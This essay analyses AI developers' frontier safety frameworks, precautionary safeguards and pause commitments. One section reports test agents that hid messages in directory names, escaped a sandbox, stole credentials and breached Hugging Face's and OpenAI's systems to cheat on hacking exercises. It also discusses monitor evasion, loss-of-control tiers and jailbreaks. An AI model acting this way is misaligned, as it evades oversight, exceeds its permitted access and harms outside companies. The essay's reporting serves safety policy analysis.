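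Under the classification test, automated research is a case for precaution because it is uncertain whether the acceleration would sustain itself. AI already contributes to AI research, which is why Anthropic had to decide how to count the contribution. Faster research might produce better AI researchers quickly enough to keep the acceleration going, or shortages of chips, data or good ideas might slow it down. Better measurement of today's models can only show whether this process has begun, and can't directly settle whether it will sustain itself.

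### Google DeepMind joins the two hazards together

In version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025), Google DeepMind described levels of "instrumental reasoning" at which a model might be able to undermine human control. It called these levels exploratory and illustrative, so it set no criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company was also adding misalignment to its thresholds for automated research. Models able to speed up AI research to "potentially destabilizing levels" might act without anyone directing them, and companies are likely to build such models into their own development work.

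Version 3.1 merged the two hazards into one domain. Its critical levels are about research ability. Below them is a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances. Google DeepMind now has criteria for deploying a model that reaches this tracked level. The company must consider its security adequate, and either safeguards must have made the remaining risk acceptable or the company must judge that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous.

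On the disputed step, Anthropic assumes for the purpose of its threshold that a model might have the goal, while Google DeepMind can clear a capable model on the ground that it probably doesn't. Judgements about a model's inclinations have the least support from current science, so they are a weak basis for dropping safeguards, though more defensible at the tracked level, which concerns significant rather than severe harm. At the critical levels, a low estimate of the model's inclinations counts in its favour but does not replace safeguards. In both cases, the deployment criteria cover external release and high-risk internal use, but not further development.

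Google DeepMind can judge how much a model speeds up AI research by looking at how much its own work has accelerated. It has no comparable evidence for weapons, where tests of a model's knowledge need a margin because a terrorist group might try harder than any tester did to get dangerous help. Nobody is likely to try harder than Google to speed up Google's research, so the company needs less guesswork about what others could achieve with the same model. However, outsiders can't see the data. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version, welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

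### The agents that left their test

Until 2026, most evidence on misaligned behaviour came from experiments that researchers had arranged, but nobody arranged the attack on Hugging Face that July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. But in May, during earlier training runs, agents had started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and had found they could reach the internet through it. OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage in early July, which wiped the notes. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board by hiding messages in directory names.

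They then looked for answers elsewhere. One agent found Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online, and others combined these with previously unknown security flaws. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including login details from a security monitoring tool that the company used. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to the attack, more than a week after the agents had first used the stolen logins.

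The agents' motive was to cheat on the exercises. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the right answer, but they had read about the exercises online and believed that the scoring system would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so much of the attack could not have improved their scores.

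These events are stronger evidence for some steps in the route to sabotage than for others. They are strong evidence that a model would act outside an experiment, because the agents attacked real companies' systems without any human telling them to. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing before release, so the behavior is not unique to OpenAI's models.

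The evidence is weaker on whether a model would form a damaging aim. The agents caused damage as a means of getting a good score. Some drifted from their own tasks and began collecting access and login details because these might be useful to the group, which is closer to what misalignment theorists have worried about. But some agents recognised the activity as hacking and refused to take part. One that had objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

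There is little sign that the agents could hide what they were doing from someone who looked. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and in that reasoning the agents openly discussed their plans, including doubts about whether they had permission. OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests at the time. When the company later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it concluded that the system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight.

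OpenAI has a partial explanation for the behaviour. During one of the training runs behind the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and cheated in complex ways, and the training rewarded them for it. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages grew out of other training, in which it had taught agents to work together. It says only that the rewarded cheating "may have contributed". This explanation is not enough to predict when the next model will do the same.

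Since the July 2026 incident, it has been an established hazard that an AI agent might break out of a poorly secured test and attack other computers while pursuing its task. How often this will happen and how much damage it will do are still uncertain, and safeguards make a large difference to both. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Sabotage by a model with a lasting, concealed aim, severe enough to raise the odds of a global catastrophe, is still a case for precaution.

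### How OpenAI judged its own rules

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that loss-of-control incidents are possible with today's models. Its framework had no misalignment threshold, so it did not announce that a model had crossed one. The closest provision was in the High level for cybersecurity, where OpenAI had warned that a model able to escape an isolated test environment or avoid monitoring could compromise the company's ability to handle every other risk. That level requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI had therefore foreseen something very like the July incident, but it had not applied its strongest safeguards to all its internal tests.

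Four weeks after it disclosed its part in the attack, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also monitors all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the system signals a probable violation of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a rule-out standard on a very small scale, and it suits a poorly understood hazard because a mistaken pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. The monitoring is more of a burden, as OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

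OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI, since each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. Aven would call this scientific uncertainty, because OpenAI is saying that it has no accurate model for predicting what the next system will do.

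### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face the same problem on a larger scale, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI advances quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act early on thin evidence, they may commit themselves to measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, harm may occur before any protection is ready.

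The dilemma is unusually sharp for automated research because the strongest evidence of an acceleration is the acceleration itself. Waiting for evidence is useful only if it arrives in time to act on. If the rate of progress doubles and a developer needs six months of data to be sure, a year's worth of progress at the previous rate will have happened by then. At OpenAI's fivefold rate, it would be two and a half years' worth.

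The Hugging Face incident shows that warning signs can fail to reach the people who need them. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals should have led to a faster response. The company already had the evidence, so more research would not have helped much. It needed a rule about who should be told and who could stop the run, and its new procedures are meant to make both clearer.

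### Precaution in the European code

The recitals to the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refer to the precautionary principle by name. These recitals guide the interpretation of the commitments but are not commitments themselves. In them, signatories recognise that the principle is important, particularly for systemic risks that they cannot yet assess fully because scientific data are missing or poor. Signatories should therefore consider where current trends in AI adoption and research are heading when they identify systemic risks.

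This is a mild form of precaution. The trigger resembles the European Commission's from 2000, since both apply when data are too poor for a full assessment, and it is broad enough to cover caution as well. It gives rise to a duty to look ahead. The recital does not require a company to hold back a model whose dangers are uncertain, or specify who bears the burden of proof. The duty could still matter in practice for automated research, where extrapolating a trend is the main way to anticipate the hazard.

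The code's commitments probably have more effect. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company cannot leave out loss of control by arguing that good tests do not exist. Since the code also requires measurable tiers of risk, signatories must define levels for a hazard that OpenAI, under its own criteria, had largely kept on the research list.

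OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with the code and with California's law, has three tiers for loss of control:

- At the first, a model completes complex tasks reliably and deceives people only in narrow situations when someone prompts it to.
- At the second, it matches an expert on long, complex work and can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
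- At the third, it surpasses the best human experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

The July agents do not fit neatly into any of these tiers. They found and used gaps in OpenAI's defences, which is one of the company's examples for the second tier, but they left their reasoning visible. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and says they may change substantially.

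The third tier also shows the limits of requiring measurable levels for a hazard like this one. A model reaches that tier partly because monitoring has stopped working, so a clean monitoring record could come from a safe model or from the most dangerous kind. To tell them apart, a developer would need other evidence, such as the model's internal workings or the limits on what it can access.

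## Safeguards applied because a threshold could not be ruled out

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each turned on their strongest safeguards against biological misuse for the first time. Neither company had found that its model had crossed the relevant threshold, but their tests no longer showed clearly whether it had, and both chose to apply the safeguards despite the uncertainty.

A rule-out standard turns that choice into a rule. The safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold.

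### From preset tests to an affirmative case

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on preset tests. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced them with an affirmative case, a written argument that a model is far enough below each threshold. The company reasoned that preset tests might miss new dangers, or might be triggered long before a model was dangerous. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

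The procedure has five steps:

1. **Screening.** Anthropic checks whether the model is notably more capable than the last one it tested fully. That means either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. If neither applies, no further testing is necessary.
2. **Building the case.** Staff must argue that they have identified the main routes to harm and not missed a substantial one. They need strong test evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, even when researchers remove its safety training and work as hard as a realistic attacker would. They also forecast how much the results might improve before the next round.
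3. **Decision.** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the case succeeds.
4. **Default.** If it fails, Anthropic will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It applies the next set of safeguards, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and checks that the model does not need the set after that, ASL-4.
5. **Fallback.** If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic uses interim measures such as blocking some answers. If those are inadequate, it withdraws the model or, where the problem is security, deletes the weights.

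The default in step 4 moves the burden of proof to the developer. If new safeguards are required only when a preset test is triggered, a company with an inconclusive result can release the model under the old ones, but under the rule-out standard it must apply the new ones. A footnote to the policy says there may be a "substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company cannot rule out the risk.

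This default makes sense when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they could prevent, because they are then worth applying even if the model probably hasn't reached the threshold. But Anthropic never said how low a probability had to be before it counted as ruled out. The policy uses the terms "unlikely" to reach a threshold and "sufficiently" far below it, which leave much to the judgment of the people making the decision.

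Those people work for the developer. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong discussion, a critic objected that the final decision rests with a chief executive who has a huge incentive to deploy. Another participant replied that the chief executive only approves or rejects a report arguing that the model is below the threshold, and that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either. The reply is right about the procedure, but the conflict of interest remains. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults, see the decision before the company goes ahead, but the policy does not require their agreement.

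### Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic deployed under ASL-3. Anthropic's rule-out tests set a fairly low bar, so a model that falls short of it is very probably below the threshold. Its rule-in tests are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. They have higher bars and typically involve people attempting a task with the model's help, which makes them much harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, so a model could reach the bar on many of them and it would still be unclear whether the model was dangerous.

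In the main trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at Deloitte marked the plans.

| Group | Average score | Score relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
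| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. The margins of error support that judgement. If the internet group's true average were 13 points higher and the Opus 4 group's 13 points lower, the uplift would be only about 1.3 times. If the internet group's were 13 points lower and the Opus 4 group's 13 points higher, it would be about 6.3 times. Neither extreme is likely, but a trial this small cannot reliably show whether a model's uplift is above or below 2.8 times.

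By this multiple, the trial could have cleared Opus 4 but could not have shown that it was over the upper bar. As the LessWrong post *Claude 4 You* pointed out, five times 25% is 125%, so even perfect plans would have shown an uplift of only 4 times. In a reply quoted in the post, someone evidently from Anthropic conceded that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out" and said that the company also measures uplift in other ways.

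The other results were mixed:

- **Long virology tasks.** A score below 50% would rule out the ASL-3 capability and a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in. With five attempts at each of two tasks, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%.
- **Bioweapons knowledge.** Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions. The bar was 27, and the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten them on 18.
- **Evading DNA screening.** Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. No model could produce a design that would both work and get past the screening.
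- **Expert testing.** Biosecurity specialists found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many people.

All the participants in the planning trial also had critical failures. Anthropic remained unsure how much practical laboratory skill matters compared with theory, and how far help on a test would translate into help in the real world. It used a probabilistic model to make its best estimates of the latter.

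A comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, shows how much judgement the standard involves. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, both in the range that calls for more evaluation, but Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3. The decision is defensible because Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 was close to Sonnet 3.7's 1.53, but the trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4.

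Anthropic called the safeguards for Opus 4 "a precautionary measure" in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and said it had not determined whether the model required them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the worry was that the model could help a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh, make a far more destructive weapon. Besides the test results, Anthropic was acting on a decision it had made after releasing Sonnet 3.7, which was to apply the safeguards to its next top model whether or not it had established a need. It wanted them ready before they became compulsory and expected to improve them through use.

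The main safeguard was a set of filters, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get around a model's protections, and the long sequences of help that a weapon-maker would need. Some vetted customers were exempt from the filters. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards and paid researchers to report jailbreaks. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored, so that stealing such a large file would take longer and be easier to detect.

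Anthropic said it "may remove or adjust" the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. The announcement set no deadline for determining this and specified no result that would be sufficient to support that conclusion.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for users. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it chose "a precautionary approach" and treated the model as High, the level that requires safeguards before release.

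OpenAI's main reason was that earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each recent improvement might look minor, but together they could put a model over it. This is a good argument against judging every release only by comparison with the last one, since a company that did so might never notice that a model had crossed the threshold.

No single test settled whether the agent had reached the threshold. It did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, where even the much older GPT-4o was above the human average. It had the best score of any OpenAI model for finding errors in laboratory protocols, but was below the median expert's 42%. On questions about tacit knowledge, it beat the expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but not the experts' consensus (80%). SecureBio, an outside tester, chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. The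 agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3.

OpenAI warned that its 95% confidence intervals for automated tests might be too narrow, especially for small sets of questions. The intervals reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts, but not all the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Seven experts who each spent a few hours with the model thought it could greatly help graduate students and other researchers who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

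OpenAI also gave novices two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous agents. Each person took one quiz with ChatGPT agent and the other with only search engines and similar resources.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3% | 50.5% ± 7.9% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% | 36.9% ± 9.7% |

If the groups are independent, the agent's effect was a gain of 5.8 points (give or take 9) on the first quiz and a loss of 0.9 points (give or take 12) on the second. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, and the results are fairly good evidence against one, but they don't rule out a moderate benefit. Participants also used the product with its safeguards on, so the quizzes are evidence that it gave novices little help in that form, but don't measure what the model could have done without safeguards.

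OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical help with biology that could be used for good or harm. A fast filter then picked out conversations about biology, and a second, slower model judged whether each answer was safe to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught about 84% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with biological weapons, and planned a less restricted version for vetted researchers. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks in early versions, and OpenAI patched them all.

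OpenAI gave no terms for lifting the biological safeguards and did not say what evidence would show that the model was below High. It said it might revisit other launch restrictions, such as disabling the agent's memory, and would update its assumptions about attackers as conditions changed.

### Later activations

OpenAI carried the biological safeguards over to later models, including GPT-5 and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex System Card*, the coding model built on it.

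The next new activation was for hacking, with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* and the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* had described two earlier coding models as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card states, in almost the same words used for ChatGPT agent, that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but could not rule it out. One of the new safeguards, described in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automatically sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable of hacking.

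In August, OpenAI applied the same reasoning one level higher. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development.

The table sets out the main activations at the two companies.

| Model | Date | Domain | Stated reason | Kind of doubt | Measure | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
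| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Biological and similar weapons | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Measurement, including how far test results carry over to real use | Biological filters, tighter security | Evidence still ambiguous in February 2026; similar protections now a standing commitment |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence, but small gains might have added up | Measurement, including how far test results carry over to real use | Refusal training, two-stage filter, bans | OpenAI continued the treatment for later models |
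| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High, like GPT-5 | Measurement | Safeguards for High | OpenAI continued the treatment for later models |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Cyber | Could not rule out High | Measurement | Monitoring, trusted access, rerouting of risky requests | OpenAI later assessed a successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Cyber | Could not rule out Critical | Measurement | Isolated testing, stronger protection of the weights, monitoring, a pause in some internal work | Found to be Critical on 1 September |
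| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Biology and chemistry | Three of four tests passed their cut-offs | Measurement, including how far test results carry over to real use | Safeguards for High | OpenAI says laboratory studies may change its view |

Astra's cyber status is the only one in the table that the company later settled for the same model. OpenAI took less than four weeks, while Anthropic still had no clear answer about biology nine months after releasing Opus 4. The difference comes mainly from what each company could safely test. OpenAI could have Astra attack a real browser and operating system in a laboratory, which is very close to the capability in the threshold, but no company can test a biology threshold by asking a novice to make and release a pathogen.

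### Were these decisions precautionary?

Under the classification test, all the activations in the table were cautionary. In the two 2025 decisions, the concern was that a novice could make a known weapon with a model's help. Both companies compared their models' results with what experts or unaided novices could do, and the comparisons were inconclusive. Neither company was waiting for scientists to establish that the hazard was real.

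If a perfect test had shown that Opus 4 could not significantly help a novice, Anthropic would have had no reason to keep the new safeguards, except to practice running them. No measurement of the product could have settled the dispute over CFCs in the same way.

The companies still have a reasonable case for calling their decisions precautionary. The word fits one of the Society for Risk Analysis's definitions of the precautionary principle, which covers action before there is conclusive evidence of harm. Anthropic's decision also closely resembled the measures the European Commission had in mind in 2000. The company assessed the evidence first, chose a fairly narrow restriction, called it provisional and promised further study. OpenAI's decision fits that pattern less well because it came without terms for review.

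A stronger argument is that the uncertainty is scientific by Aven's criterion because of the gap between performance on written tests and success in the laboratory. Improving the written tests would not close that gap.

Both companies define their thresholds by how much a model helps people, not by what it knows. The doubt about laboratory skill is therefore a doubt about whether written tests are a good substitute for measuring that help. This is still measurement uncertainty, though it is unusually hard to resolve, so "cautionary" describes the safeguards better than "precautionary". Anthropic came close to using the word when it announced Opus 4, saying that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution".

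### The zone of ambiguity

In the February 2026 post describing the "zone of ambiguity", Anthropic admitted that preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that crossing one would be a public event, and that it would then apply its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, some of its models had clearly approached a threshold without clearly passing it. That was enough for Anthropic to apply safeguards to its own models, but it made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

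Under the rule-out standard, a developer can commit to applying safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model is dangerous. But a government asked to restrict a whole industry, or a competitor asked to accept the same burden, will probably want evidence of danger, and a company's statement that it cannot prove its model safe does not provide that.

Slow studies also make provisional safeguards hard to remove. Suppose a laboratory trial of Opus 4 takes a year, and Anthropic has meanwhile released two stronger models. If the trial shows that Opus 4 greatly helps novices, the stronger models probably do too, and the safeguards should stay. If it shows no such help, Opus 4 may not need the safeguards, but the result can hardly ever justify removing them from the stronger models, which may help novices more.

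Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards began as a provisional measure and became permanent, although the question that prompted them was still open. In 2025, Anthropic said it might remove them if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. In version 3.4 of its policy, it promises to "maintain or improve" them and to keep them at least as robust over time, and it no longer treats them as something a better study of one model could end. That may well be the right outcome, since the models have become much more capable and Anthropic found the cost reasonable.

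Meeting the requirements of higher levels is a bigger problem. The filters were affordable, so Anthropic lost little by applying them to a model that might not have needed them. ASL-4 and ASL-5 would probably have required much stronger security. RAND describes its highest security level, aimed at the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". If Anthropic had kept the rule-out standard at those levels, it could have had to stop work after an ambiguous test result until it had defences that no company can yet build alone.

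Anthropic said that defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet would undermine the policy's intent. It instead separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations still put the burden of proof on developers, who should make "a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for known biological weapons but doesn't guarantee it. The company kept the rule-out standard's demand for proof, but failing to provide that proof no longer has an automatic consequence, except in a few situations that depend on competitors.

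### Did the companies keep their commitments?

When a company applies safeguards without deciding a model's status, outsiders may struggle to tell which commitments are in force. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the official announcement was more guarded and said there was no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Someone who read only the post would think the model had crossed the threshold, which the announcement left uncertain.

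Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4 was unclear about whether its policy required the stronger safeguards. It said the company must apply them if it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, but then presented them as a proactive choice that the policy allowed. If the safeguards were voluntary, Anthropic could withdraw them more freely.

The evidence behind such a decision can also be hard to judge. Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4 and whether existing tests could support it.

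The natural reply is that an if-then commitment is a promise to have safeguards, and a company that applies them has kept it, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. Requiring a finding that the model has crossed it would also give companies a reason to delay that finding. This is a good answer for the safeguards themselves, and it is the main advantage of a rule-out standard.

The argument is less convincing where other duties depend on the model's status. For example, OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity also requires protection against misaligned behaviour when the company uses a model widely in its own work. Customers can notice a new filter, but they can't see whether a company that "treats" a model as High has also met the internal requirements.

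A company can also change a commitment's requirements shortly before it has to meet them. On 14 May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft by an employee. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic changed the standard so late that meeting the revised version does not show whether it could have met the earlier one.

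## Pauses, delays and restricted releases

From 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic later said the promise applied whether or not other developers did the same.

Anthropic removed this promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now describes a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. In the announcement, it also blamed the zone of ambiguity, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of meeting its highest standards alone.

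Anthropic relaxed its commitment because of what it had learned about competitors and governments. That is reason to doubt that a pause by one company alone would achieve much, but it is not evidence that the models had become safer. The European Commission, by contrast, expects authorities to relax a precautionary measure when they learn more about the hazard.

Anthropic's new policy relies more on weighing risks against benefits. The company must explain in its regular risk reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also sets public safety goals and grades its own progress, but it says the goals are not hard commitments.

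### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which its policy defines as one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
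- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

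Neither promise covers a close race in which one serious competitor is careless. This gap is deliberate, since the prospect of such a race led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. But such a race may also be the most likely situation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a clear lead.

The burden of proof has also changed. Under the old rule-out standard, Anthropic strengthened safeguards when it was unsure about a model. Its promise to delay now covers two situations, and each requires clear or strong evidence, so Anthropic is not bound to delay when it is unsure about competitors. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither situation covers a model that could help design a new pathogen but could not automate AI research.

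Under the policy, these commitments "do not preclude us from taking cautionary action", such as holding back a model, in other circumstances. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in such cases. It added this point in April 2026 and described the revision as mostly a clarification. In Aven's wider sense of the word, any such pause is "cautionary", whether or not science has established the hazard. A company is always free not to release a product, so the wording mainly clarifies that the two situations are not a complete list.

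### What competitors can change

OpenAI and Google DeepMind start from what a model can do, but both also take account of competitors.

| Developer | When it must hold back | How a competitor can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | When a highly capable model lacks the required protections and one of the two situations applies | A close competitor with weak safeguards can prevent either promise from applying |
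| OpenAI | Before release at the High level, and during development as well at the Critical level, until it meets the safeguard requirements | If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own |
| Google DeepMind | Before release, until it judges the remaining risk acceptable | A similar public model with weaker safeguards can count in favour of release |

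OpenAI's exception is easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's conditions because it depends on a competitor having released something, whereas Anthropic may have to judge what a competitor is about to develop in private. OpenAI must stay more protective than the competitor, but if several companies were each only slightly more protective than the least careful one, standards could fall with every release.

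### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk other developers' models already pose. A developer whose model adds little risk can argue that pausing on its own would sacrifice the model's benefits and make the world little safer. When this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as its executives. It must also compare itself with competitors and report what it has done to encourage regulation.

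The argument is strongest for the misuse of known weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that a terrorist group has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with a competitor's unprotected model. A second unprotected model of the same quality would barely raise that chance, because the group needs only one such model. The developer can also run its usual tests on the competitor's public model, which gives it some basis for estimating the added risk.

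But if three companies release equally helpful models, each can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing to what the other two provide, even though together they have raised the group's chance from 1% to 3%. The reasoning is sound only if the other companies' risks are unavoidable, and the companies or their governments might be able to avoid them by agreeing on a common standard. It is also a better argument for releasing a model than for dropping its safeguards. Anthropic found its biological filters affordable, so they could be worth keeping even if they reduced the total risk only slightly.

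The marginal risk of cyberattacks from releasing a model changes over time. When a model is far better at hacking than any other, attackers have no substitute for it, so nearly all the risk it poses is marginal. Once competitors catch up, the marginal risk may be small. This favours restricting access for a few months while defenders repair the flaws the model can find.

Misaligned models are different because each one is a separate source of danger. Suppose three companies each run a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is 3.96% with two of the models and 5.88% with all three, so the third company adds 1.92 percentage points, almost the full 2%. That company cannot excuse its own risk by pointing to the others, so it has to argue that its presence makes the others safer or keeps a worse company from getting ahead.

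A LessWrong commenter, replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argued that a careful company should not stop alone if things have an 80% chance of going well when it moves quickly but only a 60% chance when somebody else does. The figures were illustrative.

Whether a careful company should stay in the race depends partly on whether its participation makes everyone hurry. Suppose it has a one-in-three chance of winning if it stays, which raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by 10 points whoever wins, the chance falls to about 57% and the company should have stopped. Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

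This comparison is even harder when the hazard is unsettled. The developer must estimate the probability that its own model will cause a catastrophe, estimate the same probability for its competitors' models, and predict how those competitors would respond to a pause. If informed people put the first figure anywhere between 0.1% and 20%, the second is at least as uncertain, because competitors keep much of their training secret. A developer could make a pause look either wise or foolish by choosing figures within those ranges. Yet Anthropic's two promises to delay apply only to automated research, where the hazard is unsettled.

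The same ignorance weakens the case for a long pause by one company, since advocates of the pause also have to guess what competitors would do. A short delay is easier to defend because the company can still choose to wait longer and is unlikely to lose its place among the leaders.

### The critics and Amodei's defence

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, despite having "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

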